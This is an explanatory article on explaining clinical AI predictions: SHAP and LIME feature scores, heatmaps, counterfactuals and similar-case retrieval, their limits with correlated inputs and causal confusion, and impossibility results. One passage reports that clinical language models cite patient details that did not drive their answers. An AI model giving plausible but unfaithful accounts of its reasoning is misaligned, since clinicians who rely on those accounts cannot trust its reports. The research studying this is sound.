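# Explaining Clinical AI by Feature Influence, by Example and by Heatmap

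## What does it mean to explain a clinical AI's prediction?

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses data about a patient to predict, for example, whether an infection is about to turn dangerous or whether an X-ray shows fluid around a lung. Developers usually fit this software to thousands of past cases rather than write its rules by hand, and its output is usually a number without reasons. An explanation is a further output that relates the number to the data used to produce it. Three kinds are common in medicine. One scores each item of patient data for its effect on the prediction, another shows comparable cases, and a third colours the regions of an image that affected the result.

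### Two kinds of system

Some clinical models estimate a risk from a patient's records and laboratory values. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a common target because early treatment matters and early signs are vague. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, a model that ran in two emergency departments in San Diego. Every hour, it used each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, existing illnesses and medicines to compute the risk that sepsis would begin within four hours. If the risk passed a threshold, an alert appeared when a nurse opened the chart.

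The Sepsis ImmunoScore is more like a blood test because a clinician has to order it. It combines up to 22 measurements into a probability and one of four risk categories. In *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*, Watson, Updike and colleagues (2026), many of them employees of the score's maker, applied it to 6,027 hospital patients with a suspected serious infection. Sepsis was present in 8% of patients in the lowest category and 84% of those in the highest.

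Other models work on images. A typical one takes a chest radiograph and returns a separate score for each finding on a list, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. Developers train these models on large public collections. The two largest hold 377,110 and 224,316 radiographs (Patrício, Neves and Teixeira, 2023, *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification*). For most such collections, a simple program extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, so some labels are wrong. VinDr-CXR, a smaller collection of 18,000 images, has annotations made by radiologists, including a box around each finding. Researchers can compare heatmaps with such boxes.

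### From data to a score

Most image models, as well as COMPOSER, are neural networks, which calculate their output in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds the products, applies a simple curve or cut-off, and passes the result on. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the final output matches the known answers in past cases. A large network has millions of weights, and hardly any of them means anything by itself. People call such a model a black box because anyone with access can inspect every number in it and still not know why one patient scored high.

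What leaves the last layer is a raw score, which can be any number, negative or positive. For a yes-or-no finding, a fixed formula converts the raw score *z* into a probability *p*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A raw score of 0 becomes a probability of 50%, a score of 2 becomes 88%, and a score of −2 becomes 12%. The same increase in score can raise the probability by different amounts. Going from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, while going from 3 to 4 adds only about 3. For the same patient, an explanation that divides up the raw score can therefore look quite different from one that divides up the probability.

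A gradient is the rate at which a score changes when one input changes by a tiny amount and the others stay the same. Suppose a patient's lactate, a blood marker that rises when tissues lack oxygen, goes from 2.0 to 2.1 and the raw score goes from 1.00 to 1.03. The gradient is then about 0.3 per unit of lactate. An image has one gradient for every pixel. Gradients take little computation, but they describe only the effect of small changes, so the gradient of 0.3 may not predict how much the score would change if the patient's lactate returned to normal.

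An embedding is the list of numbers a network uses internally to represent a whole case, usually taken from a layer near the end. Training tends to give similar lists to cases that need similar outputs. The distance between two lists can therefore measure how alike two patients are for the prediction task, though a clinician might group the same patients differently.

Developers usually report a model's performance as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or often just AUC). The curve plots the share of sick patients the model flags against the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The AUROC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

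A model can have a high AUROC even when most of its alerts are false. COMPOSER's AUROC was between 0.938 and 0.945, yet at the threshold the San Diego team chose, which catches 80% of sepsis cases, earlier work had found only 20.1% of alerts to be correct, or about one in five. Most patients in an emergency department do not have sepsis, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alerts. The ImmunoScore has a lower AUROC, 0.82 (SOFA, an established bedside score of organ failure, reached 0.72 on the same patients). But clinicians order it only for people they already suspect of infection, and 35.2% of the patients in the study had sepsis. Watson and colleagues' figures imply that about 59% of patients who scored above its medium category had sepsis.

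### Who wants an explanation, and for what

None of these figures explains an individual patient's score. In a review for radiologists, *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026) ask the reader to imagine a pathology report containing only the word "malignant" and a confidence of 94%, which few doctors would consider enough to operate on.

Which explanation is useful depends on who needs it. Developers want to find and fix faults. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration but not on its behalf, gives the example of a model biased against a group of patients because its training data were unbalanced. A developer who learns this can collect more data, but a clinician using the model can only decide whether to rely on its output for a particular patient.

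Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023), in *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction*, point out that doctors also need to justify their decisions to colleagues and patients, whether or not the law requires an explanation. Patients have an interest in knowing how their data was used in a decision and whether the result is correct. A list of 22 weighted laboratory values may be useful to the doctor but of little help to the patient.

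### Which data counted, which cases is this like, where in the image

A feature is one input to a model, such as an age, a lactate value or a region of an image. A feature-influence explanation gives each feature a score for how far it raised or lowered the prediction for one patient. The scores usually appear on screen as a bar chart. *Development of interpretable machine learning models for predicting the probability of sepsis* presents an online sepsis calculator for intensive-care patients with scarred lungs. The calculator shows the risk as a percentage, with the features that raised it in red and those that lowered it in blue.

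Products in hospitals often show less. COMPOSER's alert lists the model's "top reasons". The ImmunoScore report displays the measurements that most influenced the result. Red has another meaning there. It marks a value outside the normal range, and an arrow shows whether the value is high or low. An abnormal value is not necessarily an influential one, and a hurried reader who moves between the two displays could easily confuse them.

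Example-based explanations show other cases, real or generated, for comparison with the current one. The screen might show a new radiograph beside a few past ones with known diagnoses, or pair a region of the image with a prototype, meaning a typical case or part of one that the model associates with a disease. Another kind, the counterfactual, is a minimally changed version of the case for which the model would give a different prediction. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed nurses and physicians counterfactuals for a model that predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. In one, blue lines traced a patient's actual heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen supply over time, and dotted red lines traced the altered values that would have taken the patient out of the top 5% of risk.

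A heatmap, also called a saliency map, is a colour overlay meant to show which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction. A radiologist might see a warm-coloured patch over a nodule in a lung scan, for instance. Heatmaps are by far the most familiar explanation in radiology. In the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, 37 studies (72.5%) used methods that produce heatmaps or similar overlays of feature importance. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* notes that heatmaps show "where" but not "what". For example, a red patch over the heart could mean that the model responded to the heart's size, its outline, or a pacemaker lying on top of it.

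These families overlap. A heatmap is feature influence applied to pixels, and Patrício and colleagues group the two together. The scores appear as a bar chart for tabular data and as a coloured map for images. In the study by Brown and colleagues, the altered values in the counterfactuals came from other patients' records, which makes the counterfactuals example-based, but each one also picks out a few features, as a bar chart would. The division is still useful because a coloured patch, a bar chart and a set of old cases suggest different conclusions to a clinician, who can misread each in different ways.

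### One patient or the whole model

All the displays so far explain a single prediction. Patrício and colleagues give the example of a model that predicted no stroke for a 13-year-old girl from her age, body mass index and blood glucose. Her age had the largest influence on the result. To explain the whole model, a developer can collect influence scores over thousands of patients and rank the features by their typical influence. Age might well rank first again, but the ranking would not show that age lowered the predicted risk for this girl, and a feature near the bottom could still decide the prediction for an unusual patient. Researchers call explanations of a single prediction local and explanations of the whole model global. A clinician at the bedside mostly needs local explanations, while a hospital deciding whether to buy the software has more use for global ones.

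Explanations also differ in where they come from. If a model is not itself readable, a separate method can compute an explanation after training, called a post hoc explanation. Other models are readable by design. SOFA, for example, adds up points for failing organs, and anyone can follow the sum. Some researchers would prefer such models wherever they perform as well as unreadable ones. But Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against accepting without evidence that a model is readable by design. Many people had regarded attention, a set of weights inside language-processing networks, as a built-in explanation of what the network used, until several studies cast doubt on it.

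### Faithful and plausible

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how closely it matches what a clinician expects to see. These are separate strengths, but people often confuse them because a heatmap that highlights the tumour seems to show that the model has found it.

An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Lago and colleagues describe a flawed classifier that tells sick patients from healthy ones by patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlights this background is implausible, because there is no disease there, but it is faithful, because the classifier relies on that background. The heatmap exposes a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the disease. A user who dismisses the heatmap as a malfunction misses a useful warning about the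 classifier.

Language models clearly show the opposite mismatch, because they write out their reasons in fluent prose that can sound right to a doctor without reflecting what drove the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compared the patient details that clinical language models cited with the details that drove their answers. In one case the answer did depend on heart anomalies, low parathyroid function and DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. The model also cited unusual physical features present from birth and the mother's substance use, but neither had driven the answer. Unusual facial features are common in DiGeorge syndrome, so a doctor would have accepted the physical features as a reason. Only 19.2% of the symptoms the models cited had driven the answer. The share was highest for anatomical details, at 31.8%.

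Aktas and colleagues consider the plausible but unfaithful explanation the more worrying of the two, because nobody can tell it from a faithful one by looking. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and would exclude human judgement from measuring faithfulness, because a person who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

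They also argue that people performing better with an explanation than without one doesn't prove that it explains the system's answer. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting would reveal nothing about how the system reached any answer.

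To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers have to experiment with a model. They can delete the feature with the highest score and check whether the output changes more than when they delete a feature with a low score. They can also run the explanation method on a simple model whose workings are fully known, and compare the explanation with those workings. No method is likely to do perfectly on either test, because an explanation simplifies the model's calculation and will depart from it for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is, for which model and on which kinds of case, rather than ask only whether it is faithful.

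## How is a prediction divided among a patient's data, and what does the result show?

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a formula for dividing a payoff among the people who earned it together. Researchers now use it to divide a prediction among a patient's features. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the prediction across every possible order of revealing the features to the model. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, a family of methods for estimating these values, in a 2017 paper. According to *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinical researchers, many people regard SHAP as the gold standard for explaining a single prediction.

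### Dividing up 26 percentage points

Suppose a sepsis model uses only lactate, heart rate and age. Without any of a patient's values, it predicts a risk of 10%. Given one value, it predicts 22% from lactate, 14% from heart rate or 12% from age. Given two, it predicts 34% from lactate and heart rate, 24% from lactate and age, or 16% from heart rate and age. Given all three, it predicts 36%. Explaining this patient's result requires dividing the 26-point increase from 10% to 36% among the three features.

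If the features are revealed one by one, the amount each adds to the risk depends on the order. Heart rate adds 4 points if it comes first (from 10% to 14%) and 12 points if it comes straight after lactate (from 22% to 34%). Shapley's formula averages each feature's contribution over all six orders.

| Order | Lactate adds | Heart rate adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate, heart rate, age | 12 | 12 | 2 |
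| Lactate, age, heart rate | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Heart rate, lactate, age | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| Heart rate, age, lactate | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| Age, lactate, heart rate | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Age, heart rate, lactate | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **16** | **8** | **2** |

Many orders contain the same step, so the usual formula groups them. For feature *j* out of *n* features, the Shapley value is

*φ*(*j*) = Σ over *S* of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *j*) − *v*(*S*) ]

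*S* is any set of the other features, including the empty set, |*S*| is the number of features in it, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only those features are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*. For heart rate, the fraction is 1/3 when *S* is empty, 1/6 when *S* is lactate alone, 1/6 when *S* is age alone, and 1/3 when *S* is both. The score is therefore 1/3 × 4 + 1/6 × 12 + 1/6 × 4 + 1/3 × 12 = 8.

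Yet no single change to this record moves the risk by 8 points. Withholding heart rate from the full record lowers the output by 12 points, and adding it to an empty record raises the output by 4. The two figures differ because lactate and heart rate together raise the risk by 24 points, 8 more than the sum of their separate effects. The formula gives half of the extra 8 to each. A doctor might argue that a fast heart rate is worrying only when lactate is high, and that lactate should get all 8 of the extra points. The eight outputs cannot show which division is right. Shapley proved that his division is the only one that follows a short list of reasonable rules, such as that the shares add up to the total and that two features with identical contributions get identical shares.

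### Estimating the scores

Most models cannot run on a record with gaps, so SHAP has to define what "lactate not known" means. It fills each gap with values from a reference group, such as the patients in the training data, runs the model on the filled-in copies and averages the outputs. The 10% in the example would then be the model's average output for the reference group.

Trying every combination of features becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Three features have 8 combinations, but the 22 inputs of the Sepsis ImmunoScore have 4,194,304, and each combination needs many filled-in copies. Software can use random sampling instead. In each round, it picks a random order of the features and a random reference patient. It replaces the reference patient's values with the real patient's, one at a time in that order, and records how much each replacement changes the output. After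 many rounds, it averages the changes for each feature. Halving the typical error takes four times as many rounds.

Tree models allow a faster method. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of questions, such as whether lactate is above 2, and gives the same prediction to everyone who reaches the same end point, or leaf. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (Wright, Burk and colleagues, 2024) explains that trees fitted to different samples of the same patients can give very different results, so researchers usually combine many. A random forest averages the predictions of trees fitted to different random samples. Boosting builds trees in sequence, with each new tree concentrating on the errors left by the earlier ones.

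Either way, the output is a sum over trees, and the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values, so software can handle each tree separately. Within one tree, a leaf depends only on the few features along the path to it. An algorithm can follow the branches, track the share of combinations that would lead to each leaf, and compute the Shapley values without trying each combination. Duckworth, Burns and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay*, used this method for a boosted-tree model that predicts, when a patient arrives at a Southampton hospital, how much care the patient will need after leaving. They suggest using the scores to help staff see which data to review before making the final decision.

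LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is based on the idea that a complicated model may behave like a simple one for records similar to a single patient's. The software makes many altered copies *z* of the patient's record, runs the model *f* on each, and gives each copy a weight *π*(*z*) that is larger the more the copy resembles the original. It then fits a simple model *g*, usually a weighted sum of a few features, by minimising the total of *π*(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² over all the copies. The feature weights in *g* are the explanation.

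The eight versions of the sepsis record can serve as the altered copies. If all eight count equally, the best-fitting sum gives lactate 16, heart rate 8 and age 2, which here match the Shapley values. If each withheld value cuts a copy's weight to a third, lactate gets 18 and heart rate 10. The scores now add up to 30, although the risk rose by only 26. Neither set is a mistake. The second set describes the model closer to the full record, and whoever runs LIME has to choose how close to stay. (Both SHAP and LIME can also score regions of an image, which gives one kind of heatmap.)

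### Reading the charts

A waterfall plot shows the scores for one patient. It starts at the reference average and adds a bar for each feature, usually red for a rise and blue for a fall, until it reaches the patient's prediction. For the sepsis patient, the lactate bar would run from 10% to 26%, the heart-rate bar from 26% to 34%, and the age bar from 34% to 36%. The 26% at the end of the lactate bar is different from the risk given lactate alone, which was 22%.

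Padmanabhan and colleagues give a real example from a random forest that predicts coronary artery disease from 11 features. For Patient 22, the type of chest pain lowered the predicted risk by 0.15, and the slope of one segment of the exercise heart trace raised it by 0.14. The scores for all 11 features summed to −0.19, which they describe as a risk about 36% lower than average. The two figures are consistent because −0.19 is the absolute change in probability and 36% is the relative change. Together they imply an average risk of about 53% and a predicted risk for this patient of about 34%. Some waterfall plots use the raw score instead of the probability, so their bars can't be read as percentage points.

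A cohort summary, often called a beeswarm plot, puts many patients on one chart. Each feature has a row with one dot per patient. The dot's horizontal position is the feature's SHAP value for that patient, and its colour shows whether the patient's measurement was low or high. If the dots for high lactate lie mostly on the right and those for low lactate on the left, then high lactate usually went with a higher prediction. A wide spread among dots of the same colour means that the same measurement affected the prediction differently in different patients. A simpler version ranks the features by the average size of their SHAP values, ignoring the signs.

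### A clinical screen

Clinicians who order the Sepsis ImmunoScore see SHAP results as lists. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* reproduces the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decision summary, which includes a sample screen for a patient with a score of 92 out of 100. The list titled "Parameters Increasing Risk of Sepsis" contains a breathing rate of 63 per minute, a systolic blood pressure of 77, high procalcitonin (a blood marker of bacterial infection) and four other measurements. "Parameters Decreasing Risk of Sepsis" contains platelets, creatinine, an age of 56 and a white-cell count of 11.5. A third list contains albumin, which was unavailable. The model can still produce a score in such cases because it estimates the missing value from the other inputs.

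The model is a random forest of 1,000 trees, followed by a calibration curve that adjusts the forest's output, so the final score is not a plain average of the trees. The software estimates the SHAP values with 100 rounds of sampling. It uses the same random numbers every time, so repeating the calculation on the same record gives the same result, including any sampling error. In the maker's reproducibility test, which Innolitics also lists, the intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement in which 1 is perfect) was above 0.90 for the ten most influential inputs and above 0.75 for all the others except temperature. The correlation for temperature, one of the inputs that raised the risk on the sample screen, was above 0.5.

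The FDA summary also warns that a score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis, although Watson and colleagues describe the output as a probability. If the FDA summary is right, a SHAP value of 5 means 5 points on the score's scale, not 5 percentage points of risk.

### Compared with whom?

The sample screen lists a white-cell count of 11.5 among the inputs that lowered the risk. This looks odd, because 11.5 is slightly above the normal range and a raised count is a familiar sign of infection.

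The reference group probably explains this. The baseline for the ImmunoScore is the average score in its training data, and everyone in those data had a suspected infection. Many such patients have much higher white-cell counts, so 11.5 may well be reassuring by comparison. The age of 56 may be on the same list for a similar reason, since the average age in Watson and colleagues' later group of patients with suspected infection was 64.

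Changing the reference group can even change whether a patient's SHAP values add up to a positive or negative number. In *Development and Validation of the First FDA Authorized Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Diagnostic*, Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues report that 32% of the patients used to build the model had sepsis, compared with 22% at the outside hospitals where they tested it. Suppose the average score in each group equals its sepsis rate, so the averages are 32 and 22. With the same model, the SHAP values for a patient with a score of 27 would add up to −5 against the first group and +5 against the second.

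A clinician can avoid this confusion by including the comparison in the question. The ImmunoScore's lists help explain why this patient scored higher than the average training patient with a suspected infection, but not why the patient scored higher than a healthy person or higher than yesterday. A developer who knows that clinicians will want one of those comparisons can choose a different reference group and state it on the screen.

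### Inputs that overlap

Many clinical measurements rise and fall together. Creatinine and blood urea nitrogen, for example, both increase when the kidneys fail. Suppose the two always rise and fall together, and a model uses creatinine but ignores blood urea nitrogen. The model's average output is 10%, and its output for this patient is 30%. How the software divides the 20-point difference between the two measurements depends on how it fills in the values of measurements it leaves out.

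In the interventional version of SHAP, the software fills the gaps with values from any reference patient, regardless of the known values. Knowing urea then doesn't change the average prediction, so creatinine gets 20 points and urea gets 0. In the observational version, the software uses only values that fit the known ones. Creatinine can then be inferred from urea, so each feature gets 10 points, although the model never uses urea. The first answer is better for a developer who wants to know which features the model uses. The second is closer to what each measurement indicates about the patient.

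The interventional version, which the ImmunoScore and the standard Python package use, can create patients who could not exist, because it mixes values from different people. For example, combining the sample-screen patient's systolic pressure of 77 with a reference patient's diastolic pressure of 85 makes a record in which the lower blood-pressure figure exceeds the upper one. The model never learned from such records, so its outputs for them may be erratic, but those outputs still count towards the scores.

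If a model uses two overlapping inputs, the split between them may also change when the developer trains it again. This could matter in *Association of the systemic immune-inflammation index with consciousness disturbance*, which ranks the inputs of a random forest by average SHAP size for 213 patients with a clot in the veins that drain the brain. The index comes first at 0.097, white-cell count second at 0.083, and platelet count fourth at 0.047. But the index is calculated from platelets and two types of white cell, so the three scores partly measure the same thing.

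Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, recommend repeating the SHAP analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the patients and rejecting a model if the order of its top features keeps changing. This would catch an unstable split, though a stable one can still be misleading. Another remedy is to score overlapping features as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores can fail even for very simple functions that contain one group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for group scores. In a hospital, a group score could be shown as one bar for kidney function instead of separate bars for creatinine and urea.

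### When the sign misleads

Correlated inputs can also produce a score that points the wrong way. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, against the doctor's instructions. The glucose reading *G* depends on the carbohydrates in the breakfast, *C*, on whether the patient has diabetes (*Y* = 1) or not (*Y* = 0), and on random noise *U*:

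*G* = 85 + 0.4 × *C* + 40 × *Y* + *U*

In this invented population, 15% of people have diabetes, and breakfast does not affect who has it. Yet the Shapley values for a large breakfast are negative, as if eating more carbohydrates protected against diabetes.

A glucose reading of 130 illustrates the cause. Under Martin and Haufe's assumptions, the probability of diabetes is about 87% if the patient ate 40 grams of carbohydrate and about 1% if the patient ate 80. A large breakfast is enough to explain the high reading without diabetes. Statisticians call this collider bias, which arises when two separate causes (here breakfast and diabetes) affect the same measurement and someone looks at one cause while holding the measurement fixed.

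A second invented example is more worrying because a clinician could meet it in practice. The model predicts type 2 diabetes from blood glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index (BMI). By itself, a high BMI raises the predicted probability of diabetes. But once the two sugar measurements are known, a high BMI offers another explanation for them, and its contribution turns negative. The formula averages BMI's contribution over all the combinations of measurements, and the negative contributions outweigh the positive ones. The chart then shows high BMI lowering the predicted risk, and a reader could easily conclude that a high BMI protects against diabetes.

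Both scores are calculated correctly. An accurate model has to lower its output when a patient with a high glucose reading has eaten a big breakfast, so the negative score accurately describes the model's behavior, but it doesn't show what causes diabetes.

Martin and Haufe's remedy, cc-Shapley, uses a causal diagram, whose arrows show which variables affect which. The ordinary method compares patients who happen to have a certain glucose level. cc-Shapley instead treats the glucose level as if someone had set it from outside, written do(*G*). This cuts glucose's links to breakfast and diabetes. Each contribution changes from E[*Y* | *X*, *S*] − E[*Y* | *S*] to E[*Y* | *X*, do(*S*)] − E[*Y* | do(*S*)], where E is the expected value, *X* is the feature being scored and *S* is the set of other known features. Breakfast's score becomes exactly zero, and BMI's becomes positive.

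The method requires a correct causal diagram, which nobody has for most clinical data, and it assumes that no hidden factor affects several of the variables. It is also slow, because each feature needs two fitted models for every set of other features, and with 22 inputs there are more than two million such sets per feature. Finally, it measures something different from what ordinary SHAP measures. A score of zero for the breakfast data would not show a developer whether the model uses them, because an accurate model does use them.

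Real models learn misleading associations too. Padmanabhan and colleagues recall a well-known model that learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of complications. Doctors had treated patients with asthma more aggressively, but the model had no information about that. A SHAP chart of such a model would correctly show asthma lowering the predicted risk, but a doctor who therefore treated asthma patients less urgently would endanger them.

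Even researchers sometimes read the charts as facts about patients. *Interpretive machine learning predicts short-term mortality risk in elderly sepsis patients* describes a beeswarm plot with the words "As the GCS value increases, so does the mortality rate." GCS is the Glasgow Coma Scale, on which a higher number means a more alert patient, so this would mean that more alert patients die more often. The model may have learned this pattern from a peculiarity of the data or from the other inputs, as happened with BMI, or there may be a coding mistake, and the plot alone cannot show which explanation is right.

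Zhang and colleagues want developers to compare the most influential features with established medical knowledge, ideally using a causal diagram, and to reject models whose explanations depend mainly on implausible features. This check would have caught the asthma problem, but without the diagram it could also lead a developer to reject an accurate diabetes model because of its negative score for BMI.

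### If the value changed

In the sepsis example, "heart rate +8" gives a clinician no basis for concluding that bringing the heart rate back to normal would lower the risk by 8 points. The eight outputs are only for records in which the heart rate is known or unknown, and none is for the same patient with a heart rate of 75. And a drug that slows the heart would change the number in the record, and perhaps the model's output, without treating the infection.

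Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe three mistakes of this type in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. A doctor uses a model of heart disease, and the SHAP value for age is −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient. The doctor may assume that similar patients have similar SHAP values for age. After seeing that the value is zero for a 53-year-old patient, the doctor may also assume that the first patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53. Finally, because the values rise with age across the whole chart, the doctor may assume that predicted risk always rises with age.

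All three assumptions can be false. In one of the paper's charts, patients of nearly the same age have scores for age with opposite signs. In another, the scores for age rise steadily among the 50 patients most similar to the one in question. But when the researchers raised that patient's age in the model and kept everything else the same, the predicted risk fell, because the other features' scores can also change with age. The score for chest pain during exercise varied from 0.3 to 0.5 among the similar patients who had it, so the score depended on something besides the pain.

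The second and third assumptions are safe only if the model is additive, meaning that its output is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature. The sepsis model is not additive, because lactate and heart rate have a joint effect. Günther and colleagues also prove an approximate version for a group of similar patients. If, within the group, the scores of patients with the same value of a feature have an average variance of at most *ε* for every feature, then an additive model matches the real one with a mean squared error of at most *d*² × *ε*, where *d* is the number of features. With 22 features, *d*² is 484, so the guarantee is useful only when the variance is very small.

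### What the impossibility theorems prove

Even without combinations of features, a SHAP value may give no information about how changing a feature would affect the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the patient's output minus the average output for the reference group. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from a reference case to the actual one. The theorems do not cover LIME, which is not complete, as the total of 30 in the sepsis example showed.

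Suppose a model's only input is lactate. Completeness then requires the score for lactate to equal the model's output for the patient minus its average output. If these are 40% and 15%, the score is +25 percentage points. Two models could both produce these numbers, even if one model's output is rising with lactate at the patient's level and the other's is falling. The score is the same for both, so a doctor cannot tell from it whether a slightly higher lactate would raise or lower the output.

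The general theorem needs three conditions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around the patient's value, and the reference group must include values outside that range. The class of models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the patient with simple bent lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the third condition. Random forests do not strictly meet it because their output moves in steps, but a large one can come close.

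Under these conditions, for any score and any behaviour near the patient, there is a model that has both. Now suppose a user tries to tell from the scores alone whether the output rises or falls with a feature. The user's rule has a sensitivity and a specificity, like a medical test, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss does just as well, with 0.5 for each. The same limit applies when a user wants to know whether the output responds to the feature at all.

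Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as meaning that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. But a value of zero can also arise when a feature raises the output by 6 points in half of the orders in which features are added and lowers it by 6 in the other half. Dropping a rule because of such a zero could change a trial's results.

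The theorem is also limited because its sensitivity and specificity are worst cases over all the models in the class, so SHAP could still do well on the models that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues first address this by studying a family of simple one-feature curves that does not meet the third condition. For curves drawn at random from this family, the score has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time.

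They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks, took 20 cases, and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They checked whether the scores predicted how the network's output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether the output was sensitive to the feature and in which direction it would change. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images. These results are more troubling than the theorem because they come from ordinary networks trained on real data, though the experiments cover only small changes to single features.

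### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. To see how the predicted risk depends on a patient's heart rate, for example, a doctor can have the software run the model with heart rates of 70, 80, 90 and so on, leaving the other values unchanged. Padmanabhan and colleagues call the resulting curve an individual conditional expectation plot, and they recommend such curves over SHAP for showing how changing one variable affects the risk. The curve shows how the model's prediction changes with heart rate, which a bar of +8 does not. It still describes the model rather than the patient, and some points on it may be medically unrealistic.

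A clinician looking at a finished chart usually has no way to run the model again. Günther and colleagues therefore propose that the provider run it in advance and print the results on an explanation card. For each feature, their card for doctors shows the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients, with a line through them. The software also changes the feature for each of these patients, runs the model, and draws dotted lines at the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. If the dotted lines stay close together, the doctor can read the chart as a rough guide to what would happen if the value changed. For many complex models they will be far apart, and then the card's main use is to stop the doctor from reading the chart this way.

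Written explanations of a chart's limits are easier to provide, and some charts already have them. The caption to the SHAP charts in the brain-clot study includes the warning that SHAP and LIME "do not establish causality, biological mechanism, or clinical validity." When it authorised the ImmunoScore, the FDA (2024) named misinterpretation of the results as a health risk, and it requires such software to show the information users need to interpret its outputs. The sample screen has a link labelled "How does it work and what does it mean?", but a busy doctor may never open it.

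A short line above the two lists could explain that these measurements moved the score above or below the average for patients with a suspected infection, and that treating one of them may not move it back. Klemovitch (2024), reporting the authorisation for a trade magazine, overstated what the display shows by writing that it shows how the software used each of the patient's measurements to calculate the score.

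## How do explanations by example work, and what do they show?

Doctors often compare a patient with others they have treated, so three similar lesions with their biopsy results may need less explaining than a chart of SHAP values. Developers can find or make such examples in four main ways: search an archive for similar cases, build a model that compares each image with stored prototypes, estimate which training cases shaped a prediction, or alter the patient's case until the prediction changes. Clinicians can't draw the same conclusions from all four kinds of example, even though they can look much the same on screen.

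### Searching an archive

Similar-case retrieval starts with a network that turns images into embeddings. The software computes and stores an embedding for every case in the archive. When a new image arrives, the software computes its embedding too, measures the distance to each stored one, and displays the nearest cases with their diagnoses. The usual distance between embeddings *a* and *b* is

*d*(*a*, *b*) = √[ Σ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)² ]

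where the sum runs over every position *i* in the two lists. Some systems use cosine similarity instead, which depends only on the angle between the embeddings. Lenoir, Ferrera and colleagues, in *Explainable AI in Dermatology*, list a commercial example, DermEngine Visual Search, which finds past skin lesions that resemble a new one.

Suppose a model predicts that a lesion is malignant, and these are the five nearest cases in the archive.

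| Distance | Diagnosis | In the three nearest? | In the three nearest with the predicted label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Malignant | Yes | Yes |
| 1.2 | Benign | Yes | No |
| 1.3 | Benign | Yes | No |
| 1.9 | Malignant | No | Yes |
| 2.4 | Malignant | No | Yes |

Only one of the three nearest cases is malignant, which should make a dermatologist look again at the model's prediction of malignancy. But if the software shows only cases that share the predicted label, it skips the two benign lesions and displays three malignant ones. If the model had predicted a benign lesion, the same software would have shown only benign cases, so either prediction would have looked equally well supported.

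One malignant case out of three in the unfiltered display doesn't mean a 33% risk of cancer. Doctors mostly biopsy lesions that worry them, so an archive of biopsied lesions contains a far higher proportion of cancers than doctors normally see in a clinic.

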